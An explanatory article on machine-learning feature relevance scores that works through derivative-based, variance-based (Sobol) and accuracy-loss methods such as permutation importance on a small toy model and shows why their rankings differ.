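# Feature relevance scores: how they are computed, how they rank variables, and why they explain a model only indirectly

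## What a relevance score is and what it is asked to show

A feature relevance score is a number assigned to one input of a trained machine-learning model, meant to express how much that input matters to the model's output. If a bank's credit model uses an applicant's income, age and existing debt, a relevance score for income is meant to show how much the model relies on income. Machine-learning researchers call such an input a feature, and statisticians call it a variable. Other names for the scores include feature importance, attribution and saliency. People compute them to find faults in a model, explain a decision to the person it affects, satisfy a regulator, or learn about the subject the data came from.

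The need for relevance scores grew as models became more complex. A linear regression multiplies each variable by a coefficient and adds up the results, so its coefficients can be read directly. Random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks often predict much better, but they have no such short list of numbers to read. Statisticians have been developing relevance scores as a substitute for decades. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) mentions two that go back to the statistician Leo Breiman. The first, which he introduced with co-authors in 1984, measures how much the splits on a variable improve a decision tree. The second, which he proposed in 2001, measures how far accuracy drops when a variable's values are shuffled.

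### A function, and an explanation added afterwards

For the purpose of scoring, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers, x1 to xd, and returns one number, f(x). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use this definition and assume nothing about how f works inside, so f may be a deep network, a collection of trees or anything else that turns inputs into a number. Where a model chooses among several classes, f is the model's score for one class that the analyst picks in advance. Pixels that raise the score for "dog" in a photograph may not change the score for "cat", so a relevance score means little until the analyst names the output it refers to.

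A post-hoc explanation is made after training, without changing the model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the intrinsic approach, in which designers constrain the model from the start so that its own structure serves as the explanation, as in a decision tree. Post-hoc methods are practical because they work on models that other people built with only accuracy in mind. Their requirements are usually light, such as the function having derivatives or the analyst knowing the training data. But nothing in the procedure guarantees that the explanation is faithful, meaning true to how the model behaves. Madsen and colleagues worry most about false explanations that are convincing.

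Relevance scores are one kind of post-hoc explanation. The standard definition comes from Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of roughly 400 contributions to the field. They define feature relevance methods as those that compute a score for each of a model's variables, measuring the variable's effect on the output, or the output's sensitivity to it. Comparing the scores shows how important each variable is to the model. They call feature relevance "an indirect method to explain a model". The other kinds of post-hoc explanation they list are text explanations, visualisations, local explanations that cover only part of the model's behaviour, representative examples, and simpler models that stand in for the original. These kinds overlap; for example, a relevance score for a single loan application is also a local explanation.

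This definition contains two claims, and the second needs more support than the first. If a credit model's output rises by 0.002 for every extra dollar of income, it rises by 2 for every extra unit when income is recorded in thousands of dollars. The sensitivity is a thousand times larger, but the model makes the same decisions. The sensitivities to income and age can therefore be compared only when both are on a common scale, and Zhao and Hastie accept a regression coefficient as a measure of importance only if it has been properly normalised. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, use the same six kinds of explanation but are more guarded about this one. They write that the scores give a ranking of the variables, which may not be a complete explanation but is a first step towards one.

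### Three meanings of reliance

"The model relies on income" can mean at least three things. Zhao and Hastie list them, crediting Jiang and Owen (2002). In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) make each meaning precise by asking when a variable would be irrelevant.

1. The output changes if the variable changes. This is a fact about the function alone. The variable is irrelevant if f returns the same number whatever value the variable takes, with the other variables held still.
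2. Accuracy falls if the variable is lost. This brings in the true outcomes that the model is supposed to predict. The variable is irrelevant if the best available predictor without it does as well as the best one with it.
3. The variable matters to the outcome in the world. The variable is irrelevant if stepping in and setting it to another value would leave the outcome just as likely as before.

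Strictly speaking, the third has nothing to do with the model, although readers of a ranking slide into it very easily.

A pair of barometers shows how the three senses differ. Suppose the two always show the same reading, and a model forecasts rain from their average. Changing one reading by hand changes the forecast, so the model relies on that barometer in the first sense. If that barometer is removed and the model is retrained on the other, the forecasts are exactly as good as before, so the barometer doesn't matter in the second sense. Removing both does reduce accuracy. Moving a barometer's needle doesn't cause rain, so in the third sense neither barometer matters, alone or together. Raskutti and colleagues use the same arithmetic to prove that a function can depend on a variable that carries no information of its own.

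A hospital example shows why the difference between the last two senses matters. Zhao and Hastie recount work by Caruana and colleagues (2015), who trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in the records because hospital policy sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Asthma affected the model's output and presumably improved its accuracy, but it did not protect patients, and using the model to decide whom to send home could have led to deaths.

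Conversely, a variable can matter causally but be useless for prediction. For example, a drug might prevent strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Once a model has the patient's blood pressure, knowing about the drug adds nothing to the forecast, so a score of the second kind will be zero for the drug even though it prevents strokes. Raskutti and colleagues use this pattern (a cause, a go-between and an effect) as their example of such a variable.

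People often want the third sense, or something close to it. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that in many settings the analyst cares about the process that produced the data, and studies the model only as a substitute for it. But the model alone is not enough to explain that process. Zhao and Hastie say that a causal reading of a black-box model requires good predictions, a causal diagram based on subject knowledge, and suitable plots. Sarpong and Commey argue that most attribution methods compute associations, and that the assumptions needed to interpret these as causal effects are rarely stated and even more rarely satisfied. Careful applied work tends to disclaim the causal reading openly. For instance, *Modelling the distribution of the tick Ixodes ricinus in England and Wales* presents its ten most important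 variables, with importance averaged over 25 rounds of shuffling, as material for "some non-causal interpretation" of the model's predictions.

The same ambiguity arises when a lender says its model "does not use" an applicant's sex. If sex is not among the inputs, changing it on the form does not change the prediction, and the claim is true in the first sense. But the model may give women lower scores on average, because occupation or working hours carry much of the same information. Raskutti and colleagues point out that definitions of algorithmic fairness differ in this way. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the protected attribute, while counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change the predictions. A model can meet one requirement and fail the other, and a single relevance score for sex is not enough to tell which.

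### One case or many, output or error

Whichever sense of reliance a score measures, it can be local or global. A local score concerns a single case, such as one applicant or one photograph, and a global score concerns the model over many cases. The two can disagree without either being wrong. A credit model might use "months since last bankruptcy" only for applicants who have been bankrupt. If few have been, the variable's global score will be low, even though the variable may decide the outcome for a particular applicant. A global score that averages over cases also depends on who is in the population. If the same model were used in a town where nobody had ever gone bankrupt, the variable's global score would be zero.

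If a model's output does not depend on a variable anywhere, it does not depend on it in any particular case. But a local score of zero is weak evidence about the rest of the model, because the output can be flat at one point and steep a short distance away.

The other choice is whether to measure the model's output or its error. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) separates two global scores on this basis. One measures how much the predictions vary because of a variable, and the other measures how much the variable brings them closer to the true outcomes. Suppose a badly trained sales model has picked up a meaningless pattern in store numbers. Store number shifts the predictions a good deal, so its output score is high. Those shifts bring the predictions no closer to actual sales, so its error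 score is zero or below. Anyone who can run the model can compute an output score, but an error score also requires cases with known outcomes.

Most of the methods in use belong to one of three families.

| Family | Question | Covers | Needs true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | How much does the output change when this variable changes? | One case or many | No |
| Lost accuracy | How much worse do the predictions get without this variable? | Usually many cases | Yes |
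| Shares of a prediction | How much of the difference between this prediction and a reference prediction is due to this variable? | One case | No |

The reference prediction in the last row is whatever the analyst compares the case with, such as the model's average output. Sensitivity and shares both concern reliance in the first sense, lost accuracy concerns the second, and no row covers the third.

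Two methods from the same family can still rank variables differently. Ewald and colleagues describe a data scientist who trains a random forest to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 variables, using 731 days of records. The model explains about 90% of the variation in data not used in training. She scores its variables by two methods from the lost-accuracy family. The first shuffles a variable's values and runs the finished model on the result. The second trains a new model without the variable. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began appear among the top six on both lists, but in a different order.

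Suppose a model forecasts the weather by averaging two barometers that carry the same information. Shuffling one barometer's readings makes the model forecast badly, because it still averages the two. But a new model trained without that barometer loses no accuracy. Both procedures measure how much accuracy falls when a variable is removed, so a definition of relevance based on that fall must also specify how the variable is removed and whether the model is retrained.

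### A model small enough to check by hand

With real data it is hard to tell whether two scores disagree because they measure different things or because somebody made a mistake. A toy model removes the doubt:

f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3

The three variables are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. They are therefore on the same scale, and none can serve as a proxy for another. The variables x2 and x3 appear only as a product, so the effect of each depends on the value of the other, which statisticians call an interaction. The local scores here all use a single case, (x1, x2, x3) = (1, 2, 0), for which the output is 2·1 + 3·2·0 = 2.

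The model is invented and describes nothing in the world. It is useful because its arithmetic is easy enough that anyone can work out the scores on paper. It comes with no outcomes, so measuring its error requires first deciding what it is supposed to predict. It is also about as transparent as a model gets, since it fits on one line and a reader can run it in their head.

Readers may want to write down a guess here about which of the three variables matters most to this model, and which matters most to its output of 2 in the case (1, 2, 0).

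## Measuring sensitivity with derivatives and shares of variance

The simplest way to test whether a model relies on a variable is to change that variable, hold the others fixed and look at the output. All sensitivity scores are based on this experiment. Some measure how steeply the output rises or falls, and others measure how much of the output's variance across a population comes from the variable.

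### The slope at a single case

The partial derivative of f with respect to x1 is the rate at which the output changes as x1 changes and the other variables stay put. An analyst who has no formula can approximate it by running the model twice, once on the case itself and once with x1 raised by a small amount h, and dividing the change in output by h. For the toy model f = 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, calculus gives the slopes exactly:

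∂f/∂x1 = 2  ∂f/∂x2 = 3·x3  ∂f/∂x3 = 3·x2

The derivatives at (1, 2, 0) are 2, 0 and 6. Raising x3 from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 2 to 2.6, which is six times the change in x3. Raising x2 from 2 to 2.1 doesn't change the output, because x2 is multiplied by x3, which is 0.

So x3 ranks first by this score, although x3 is 0 and the whole output of 2 comes from the term 2·x1. A derivative measures how much a small change in an input would change the output, not how much that input contributed to the current output.

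Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using these slopes to explain single classifications. For a model that outputs the probability of a class, their "explanation vector" lists the partial derivatives of that probability at the case in question. A positive entry means that a small increase in the variable would raise the probability, and the size of the entry gives the strength of the effect. They tested this on a model that predicts which chemical compounds cause mutations. Epoxides, a group of atoms that tends to make a compound mutagenic, had positive slopes in almost all compounds that were not steroids, but in steroids almost all their slopes were just below zero. Toxicologists had known since 1983 that steroids are an exception, but the model had not been given this information. A score averaged over all compounds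 would have hidden this exception.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the same derivatives to rank the pixels of a photograph. They reasoned that in a linear model, the weight on a pixel shows its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the network's derivatives at that image. The class score is most sensitive to small changes in the pixels with the largest derivatives.

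Derivatives also take little computation for neural networks. Estimating them by changing one variable at a time takes one baseline run plus one run per variable, or 10,001 runs for an image of 10,000 pixels. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives when a network is trained, computes all of them in one backward pass. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) states that this kind of calculation takes at most four to six times as much computation as running the model once, however many variables there are.

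### Units and flat stretches

A slope is measured in units of output per unit of the variable, which is why the income score in the earlier credit example grew a thousandfold when the bank switched from dollars to thousands of dollars. Units can also badly distort a ranking. Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012), in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures*, studied a simplified model of a river and a dyke, which predicts the year's highest overflow in metres from eight variables. The river's flow runs from 500 to 3,000 cubic metres per second, and the dyke's height from 7 to 9 metres. One extra cubic metre per second adds only about a millimetre of water, so flow ranked seventh out of eight by average squared slope, even though it ranked first by share of the output's variance, with 35%. Lamboni and colleagues call the slope ranking "obviously wrong" and attribute this to the mixed units.

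The usual fix is to multiply each slope by the variable's standard deviation, so that the score is the change in output for a typical change in the variable. In the toy model every standard deviation is 1, so the scores don't change. In other cases the fix makes the score depend on the population as well as the model, since income, for example, varies more in some towns than in others.

Derivatives can also give a score of zero to a variable that matters, and rescaling doesn't fix this. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the derivative score of x is 0. Yet f(2) − f(0) = 1, and x is the only variable. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that if a case differs from its reference in one variable, and the predictions differ too, that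 variable must get a nonzero score. Derivatives break this rule wherever the output has levelled off, which is usually called saturation. If a credit model's output stops rising with income above $80,000, an applicant who earns $120,000 gets a score of zero for income, even if her income is the reason the model approved her.

A slope can also be zero for other reasons, and in some of these cases the analyst can still learn which variables matter. Baehrens and colleagues describe a point in the middle of a cluster where the probability of its class peaks, so the slope is zero in every direction. The second derivatives there show along which variable the probability falls fastest, though not whether to raise or lower that variable. For x2 at (1, 2, 0), the slope is zero, but the second derivative with respect to x2 and x3 together is 3, which reveals an interaction. Where the function is flat,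 the second derivatives are zero as well, and Baehrens and colleagues suggest imitating the classifier with a smoother one and using its slopes. This gives an answer near the edge of the flat region, but it explains a slightly different model.

A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. An analyst can still change a variable by a sizeable amount and divide the change in output by the change in the variable, but the score then depends on the size of that change.

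Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, tested how well a model's slopes describe the process behind the data, using a simulated electric arc furnace whose true derivatives they knew. They trained models to predict the carbon content of the steel from about 10,000 simulated samples, explained the predictions by five methods, put all the scores on a common scale and compared them with the true slopes. Methods based on slopes matched the true slopes well when the model predicted well, and less well as noise in the training data made the model worse. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that give each variable a contribution to the prediction, did poorly even without noise. However, Kantz and colleagues concede that comparing scores with true slopes favours methods that estimate slopes. They also found that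 a single gradient was often not enough, and that averaging over ten neighbouring cases was more reliable.

### Averaging slopes over a population

Averaging over the whole population turns the local score into a global one. A plain average won't do, because rises and falls cancel. The slope of the toy model in x2 is 3·x3, which is positive half the time and negative half the time, so its mean is zero. Squaring first removes the problem. Kucherenko and Iooss define the most useful derivative-based global measure as the mean squared derivative:

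ν_i = E[(∂f/∂x_i)²]

Here E is the average over the population. The slope for x1 is always 2, so ν_1 = 4. For x2, ν_2 = E[9·x3²] = 9 because x3² averages 1, and the same reasoning gives ν_3 = 9. The variable x2, which scored zero at the single case, now ties with x3 for first place.

This measure can be large for a variable that barely changes the output, because it depends only on how steep the function is. Suppose someone added a fourth standard normal variable, x4, to the toy model through the term 0.1·sin(100·x4), a fast ripple that never moves the output by more than 0.1 either way. Its slope is 10·cos(100·x4), which has a mean square of about 50, far above the other three, yet its effect on the predictions would be hard to notice. Kucherenko and Iooss warn that rankings by mean squared derivative resemble rankings by share of variance only for models that are linear or nearly so. Learned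 models can have ripples too. Baehrens and colleagues found that one unusual training case can bend the model's surface around it, and that this distorts the slopes there more than the predictions.

### Splitting the variance

The alternative is to measure how much a model's outputs vary from case to case, using their variance (the average squared distance from the mean). The mathematician Ilya Sobol showed how to split this variance among the variables and their combinations, provided that the variables are independent.

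The split begins by writing the model as a sum of pieces. The first piece is the average output, f0. Next comes a piece for each variable alone. To get the piece for x1, hold x1 at some value, average the output over all the other variables, and subtract f0:

f1(x1) = E[f | x1] − f0

The piece for a pair of variables is the model's output averaged over all the other variables, with the pair held fixed, minus f0 and the two single-variable pieces. The same method gives the pieces for triples and larger groups, and all the pieces together add up to the model.

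For the toy model, f0 = 0. Holding x1 fixed and averaging over the other variables leaves 2·x1, because x2·x3 averages to zero. Holding only x2 or only x3 fixed leaves zero, because 2·x1 averages to zero and so does 3·x2·x3 when either of its factors varies. Holding x2 and x3 fixed together leaves 3·x2·x3. All the other pieces are zero, so the decomposition is just the model's original two terms.

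Because the variables are independent, each piece averages zero over any one of its own variables, and the product of two different pieces also averages zero. Here that product is 2·x1 times 3·x2·x3, and its average is 6·E[x1]·E[x2]·E[x3] = 0. Nothing is left over when the output is squared and averaged, so the variances of the pieces simply add:

Var(f) = Var(2·x1) + Var(3·x2·x3) = 4 + 9 = 13

The first-order index of a variable is the variance of the piece that depends on that variable alone, divided by the total variance. The total index adds the variances of all the pieces that include the variable, then divides the sum by the total variance. Kucherenko and Iooss credit the total index to Homma and Saltelli.

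- First-order indices: 4/13, 0 and 0, or about (0.31, 0, 0).
- Total indices: 4/13, 9/13 and 9/13, or about (0.31, 0.69, 0.69).

x1 is the only variable that matters according to the first-order index, but the least important according to the total index. Both indices are calculated correctly from the same two variances. They differ because the interaction 3·x2·x3 accounts for 69% of the total variance and belongs to neither x2 nor x3 alone. The first-order index leaves it out, while the total index counts it in full for both variables.

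The first-order indices here add up to 0.31, and the remaining 0.69 is the share of the variance due to interactions. The total indices add up to 1.69 because the interaction is counted twice, so they aren't shares of a whole, though readers often treat them that way. Shapley effects, which split each interaction evenly among its members, do add up to 1. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends the total index as a single-number summary of a variable's contribution, which is reasonable for a model with few interactions. For the toy model, it is more useful to report both indices, because x2's first-order index of 0 and total index of 0.69 together show that it affects the output only through interactions with other variables.

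Reporting every piece of the variance would mean estimating 2^d − 1 values for d variables, which is 7 for the toy model and more than a million for 20 variables. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) advises against estimating pieces that involve more than two variables. When there are many variables, practitioners generally compute only the first-order and total indices.

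### Which index suits which purpose

*Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025), a study of biochemical models, interprets the first-order index as the expected reduction in variance from fixing the variable. This is useful to someone who can fix only one uncertain quantity and wants to make the output as predictable as possible. In the toy model, the best choice is x1, and fixing it would reduce the variance from 13 to 9.

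The expected reduction in variance is an average over all the values x2 can take. If x2 is 0, the interaction vanishes and the variance falls to 4. If x2 is 2, the model becomes 2·x1 + 6·x3 and the variance rises to 40. The average variance is still 13, so the first-order index of x2 is zero.

The total index is useful for ruling a variable out. It equals the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other variable is known. If that share is close to zero, fixing the variable at any value will barely change the output. Kucherenko and Iooss describe this as the standard use of total indices, since it lets a modeller simplify a large model by fixing the variables that have little effect. First-order indices are unsuitable for this purpose, because an analyst who saw zeros for x2 and x3 and dropped both would lose 69% of the variance.

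Changing a variable's units from dollars to thousands of dollars doesn't affect either index, since the units cancel in the ratio. But both indices depend heavily on how far the variables range. If the toy model's variables were spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead of being standard normal, each would have variance 1/3. The term 2·x1 would contribute 4/3 and the interaction 9·(1/3)·(1/3) = 1, giving total indices of 0.57, 0.43 and 0.43. Now x1 ranks first by either index, although the formula hasn't changed. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey, notes that analysts can compute Sobol indices even for inputs that are not random, such as an engineer's design settings, by treating them as if they followed a distribution, typically a uniform one. The ranges the analysts choose then help determine the ranking.

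### Estimating the indices by running the model

We can work out the averages on paper for just a few models. The standard method requires only that we can run the model on invented cases.

1. Draw N cases at random from the population. Call this sample A. Draw N more, independently, and call them sample B.
2. Run the model on both samples, which takes 2N runs.
3. For each variable, make a spliced copy of A in which that variable's values come from B and all the others stay as they were. Run the model on each copy, at N runs per variable.
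4. For the total index, take the difference between the output for each case in A and the output for its spliced twin. Square the differences, average them, halve the result and divide by the output's variance.
5. For the first-order index, compare the spliced copy with B instead. The two share only the one variable, so whatever their outputs have in common must come from it. The covariance of the two outputs, divided by the variance, estimates the index.

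With p variables, the whole procedure takes N(p + 2) runs. One pair of cases from the toy model shows the arithmetic of step 4.

| Case | x1 | x2 | x3 | Output | Half the squared difference from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 | −3 | |
| A with x1 from B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| A with x2 from B | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A with x3 from B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 18 |

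A single pair gives a poor estimate. Over many pairs, the last column averages 4, 9 and 9, and dividing these averages by 13 gives the total indices. We halve the squared differences because the squared difference between two independent draws of a variable is, on average, twice its variance.

The N required depends on the model. Iooss and Lemaître report that 10,000 runs per variable may be necessary to estimate an index to within 10%. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. Replacing random draws with more evenly spaced ones can sometimes reduce the number of runs tenfold. For a test function of 20 variables, Lamboni and colleagues used samples of 10,000 and repeated the estimate 20 times, which took 4.4 million runs. The engineers who developed the method worried about the number of runs because a physical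 simulation can take hours to run once. A trained forest or network usually makes a prediction in a fraction of a second. For the bicycle-rental model with its 12 variables, N = 10,000 would require 140,000 predictions, which an ordinary computer can handle.

If a model is slow to run, analysts can fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation trained on a limited number of runs, and compute the indices on that. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* works through an example with 1,000 model runs. Some emulators, such as polynomial chaos, make the sampling unnecessary. Polynomial chaos writes the model as a weighted sum of polynomials chosen so that their variances add, and the squared weights then give the indices directly. The toy model is already such a sum, with weights 2 and 3 whose squares are 4 and 9. *Sensitivity analysis of image classification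 models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) applies this technique to image classifiers. Indices computed on any emulator describe the original model only as far as the emulator matches it.

### Cheaper first passes

An analyst with hundreds of variables may want to discard most of them before estimating anything precisely. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes the Morris method, named after the statistician Max Morris, as the most widely used way to do this. The method starts at a random point on a grid and moves one variable at a time by a fixed, fairly large step. For each move, it records the change in output divided by the step, which Morris called an elementary effect. It then repeats this from other random points. With r repetitions and p variables, the method takes r(p + 1) model runs, and r is usually between 4 and 10.

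The average size of a variable's elementary effects, ignoring signs, measures its overall influence. Their standard deviation shows whether that influence varies between starting points, as it does when the variable has a curved effect or interacts with others. In the toy model, with starting points drawn from the normal distributions instead of a grid, every elementary effect of x1 equals 2, so the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0. The effects of x2 are 3·x3, with an average size of about 2.4 and a standard deviation of 3. The method therefore ranks x2 and x3 slightly ahead of x1 and shows that their effects aren't constant.

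Iooss and Lemaître applied the method to the river model with five repetitions, and 45 runs were enough to show that three of the eight variables (the river's width, its length and its upstream level) had no influence. They fixed those three and continued with the other five. For the overflow, the standard deviations were small compared with the averages, which suggests that the output responds almost linearly to each variable. For the cost of the dyke, the standard deviations and averages were similar in size. So the same variables can have simple effects on one output of a model and complicated effects on another.

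The reduced computation comes with limitations. Kucherenko and Iooss point out that the large fixed step misses any effect narrower than the step, such as a spike between two grid points. A high standard deviation also can't distinguish a nonlinear effect from an interaction, or an interaction between two variables from one among five.

The mean squared derivative offers a first pass with something closer to a guarantee. For independent variables and a smooth model, it puts a ceiling on the total index:

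total index of x_i ≤ C_i · ν_i / Var(f)

The constant C_i depends on the variable's distribution. Lamboni and colleagues give it as the variance σ² for a normal variable and (b − a)²/π² for a variable spread evenly between a and b. In the toy model C is 1, so the ceilings are 4/13, 9/13 and 9/13. These equal the total indices exactly, because the model is a straight line in each variable when the others are fixed. The constant also solves the problem with units, because it is measured in the square of the variable's unit. In the river model, the scores with this constant ranked the same four variables highest as the total indices did.

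A low ceiling shows that a variable has little influence, but a variable with a high ceiling may also have little. In the 20-variable test, ten variables had next to no influence, and their ceilings were all 0.014 or lower, so an analyst could have safely dropped them. One of the active variables had a true total index of 0.165 but a ceiling of 7.98, which is useless because no index can exceed 1. Lamboni and colleagues suspect the cause is the variable's exponential distribution, which occasionally produces extreme values where the function is very steep. The ripple 0.1·sin(100·x4) would also produce a useless ceiling, near 3.8, when the true share is 0.04%. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) adds that for some heavy-tailed distributions the constant needed to compute the ceiling does not exist, and proposes weighting the squared derivatives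 to fix this.

Lamboni and colleagues estimate that derivative-based measures need 10 to 100 times fewer model runs than Sobol indices. Their own test doesn't show this saving, though they didn't design it to compare computing requirements. Estimating the Sobol indices once took 220,000 runs, and computing the derivatives by slightly changing one variable at a time took 210,000. The saving has to come from using fewer cases, since tens or hundreds may be enough to identify a variable that has no effect, or from backpropagation, which is already available for a neural network with thousands of inputs.

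### When the variables are correlated

All of the variance calculations above assume that the variables are independent. Engineers can often justify this assumption for a simulation, because they choose the inputs themselves. It is nearly always false for a model trained on data about people, because variables such as income, age and debt are correlated. Iooss and Lemaître assume independence and leave dependent inputs to more advanced work.

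Without independence, the product of two different pieces no longer averages zero, so their variances no longer add up to the total variance. In the earlier rain forecast, which averages two barometers that always agree, either reading alone determines the forecast. Each barometer therefore has a first-order index of 1, and the two indices add up to 2. Once one reading is known, the other has nothing left to explain, so each barometer's total index is 0. If the barometers were independent, neither could have a total index smaller than its first-order index, because the total includes the first-order index.

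The first-order index can also be large for a variable that the model doesn't use. Suppose the model is f = x1, and x1 and x2 are normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. Knowing x2 narrows down x1 and therefore the output, so x2 gets a first-order index of 0.8² = 0.64. This correctly shows that x2 helps predict the output, but it would mislead an analyst who wanted to know whether the output changes when x2 changes.

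The sampling procedure fails differently, because splicing one barometer's readings from sample B into sample A produces cases in which two instruments that always agree now disagree. Step 4 then gives each barometer a score of 0.25, although the total index is 0 by definition. The software prints the 0.25 without an error message. The two values differ because the definition preserves the dependence between the variables, while splicing breaks it. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two approaches agree only when the variables are independent.

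Correlation between variables causes somewhat fewer problems for derivatives than for shares of variance. The derivative at a given case depends only on the function, so correlation in the data cannot change it. For f = x1, the derivative with respect to x2 is zero, as it should be. But a derivative still describes changing one variable while the others stay fixed, and the training data may contain no such changes. The proof of the upper bound on the total index also assumes independence, so it does not hold for correlated variables.

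### Working from data alone

Sensitivity analysis developed around simulators, which accept any input the analyst chooses, while machine learning starts from a fixed table of observations. The two fields have been converging. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* presents Sobol indices and mean squared derivatives, alongside machine learning tools such as SHAP, as ways to explain a model trained to approximate a simulation.

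Some sensitivity scores measure how much the output's whole distribution, rather than just its variance, changes when a variable is known. Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues (2023) apply this approach to classifiers in *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association*. They cut a variable's range into bins and compute how often each class occurs in each bin. They then measure how far those frequencies lie from the frequencies in the whole dataset, and average the distances, giving more weight to bins with more cases. In theory the score is zero only if the variable and the class are independent. First-order Sobol indices lack this property. In the toy model, x2 has a first-order index of zero, yet the variance of the output given x2 is 4 + 9·x2², so the predictions spread out as x2 moves away from zero. A score of this kind, adapted to numerical outputs, would detect that change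 in spread.

Because the calculation needs only a table of values, Borgonovo and colleagues carry it out twice, once with the true classes and once with the model's predictions. If a variable scores high on the true classes and low on the predictions, the model has probably missed something in the data. This check needs no model runs beyond those that produce the predictions. The score measures association, however, so a variable the model never uses can still score well if it is associated with one the model does use.

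Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, also addresses the case where the analyst has one sample and can't collect more. She fits a machine-learning model to the observations and uses it to estimate first-order Sobol indices. Since these indices can miss variables that matter only in combination, she adds a second index, which measures how much predictive performance depends on access to a variable, across many subsets of the others. She proves that both estimates approach their true values as the sample grows. She also shows that the second index can select the relevant variables, but this result again requires independent inputs. Computing the second index also requires the true outcomes.

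## Measuring how much accuracy is lost without a variable

Most sensitivity scores don't use the true outcomes, so they can't show whether a variable makes the predictions better. To find that out, the analyst removes the variable and measures how much the error grows. The three common ways to remove it are to shuffle its values, shuffle them while keeping their relation to the other variables, or retrain the model without it. These methods usually agree on the ranking when the variables are independent, but their rankings can differ greatly when variables are correlated.

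### Shuffling one column

Breiman designed his shuffling score, now called permutation importance, for random forests, but it works on any trained model.

1. Take held-out cases, meaning cases with known outcomes that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on them and compute the average error.
3. Shuffle one variable's column, so that each case gets that variable's value from a random case. Leave the other columns and the outcomes alone.
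4. Run the same model again, without retraining it, and subtract the old error from the new one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh shuffles and average the results. Then move on to the next variable.

As a formula:

permutation importance of x_j = E[L(y, f(x_j′, x_−j))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

Here L is the error on one case, y is the true outcome, x_−j is all the variables except x_j, and x_j′ is a value of x_j from another case. With n cases, p variables and R shuffles of each variable, the method takes n(1 + pR) predictions and no training. The 12-variable bicycle-rental model, scored on 200 held-out days with 50 shuffles of each variable, would need about 120,000 predictions.

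The result of a single shuffle depends partly on luck. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, avoid this by giving every case the variable's value from every other case. For n cases, this takes n(n − 1) predictions per variable, or 39,800 for 200 cases. For larger datasets, they suggest splitting the cases in half and exchanging the variable's values between the halves.

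Fisher and colleagues also divide the new error by the old one instead of subtracting. A ratio of 2 means scrambling the variable doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference. The ratio can fall below 1 if, for example, a model treats a variable as raising the outcome when it really lowers it, because the scrambled values then cause less error than the real ones.

### Refitting, and why the scores differ by a factor of two

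The alternative is to delete the variable, train a new model in the same way on what remains, and compare the errors of the two models. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

refitting importance of x_j = E[L(y, f_−j(x_−j))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

The model retrained without variable j is f_−j. The method requires one extra round of training per variable, which adds little time for a small forest but a lot for a network that takes a week to train.

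Both scores are easy to work out for the toy model. Suppose the target is 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3 with no noise, and we measure squared error. The model's initial error is then 0.

Shuffling x1 changes the output by 2·(x1′ − x1). The squared difference between two independent standard normal draws averages 2, so the error rises to 4·2 = 8. Shuffling x2 changes the output by 3·x3·(x2′ − x2), whose square averages 9·1·2 = 18. Shuffling x3 gives the same average by symmetry. The permutation scores are (8, 18, 18).

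Without x1, the best predictor is 3·x2·x3, and its average squared error is the variance of 2·x1, which is 4. Without x2, the best predictor is 2·x1, because x3 alone doesn't indicate whether the product is positive or negative. Its error is 9, and the same is true without x3. The refitting scores are therefore (4, 9, 9), half the permutation scores.

The factor of two arises because shuffling adds a second source of error. The best refitted model uses the average of whatever it can't know, so its squared error is the variance of the true value around that average. The shuffled model uses another case's value, which varies just as much around the average, and the two variances add. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove the general result that, with independent variables, squared error and a perfect model, permutation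 importance is twice the total index before division by the output's variance. The sampling procedure for total indices halves its squared differences for the same reason.

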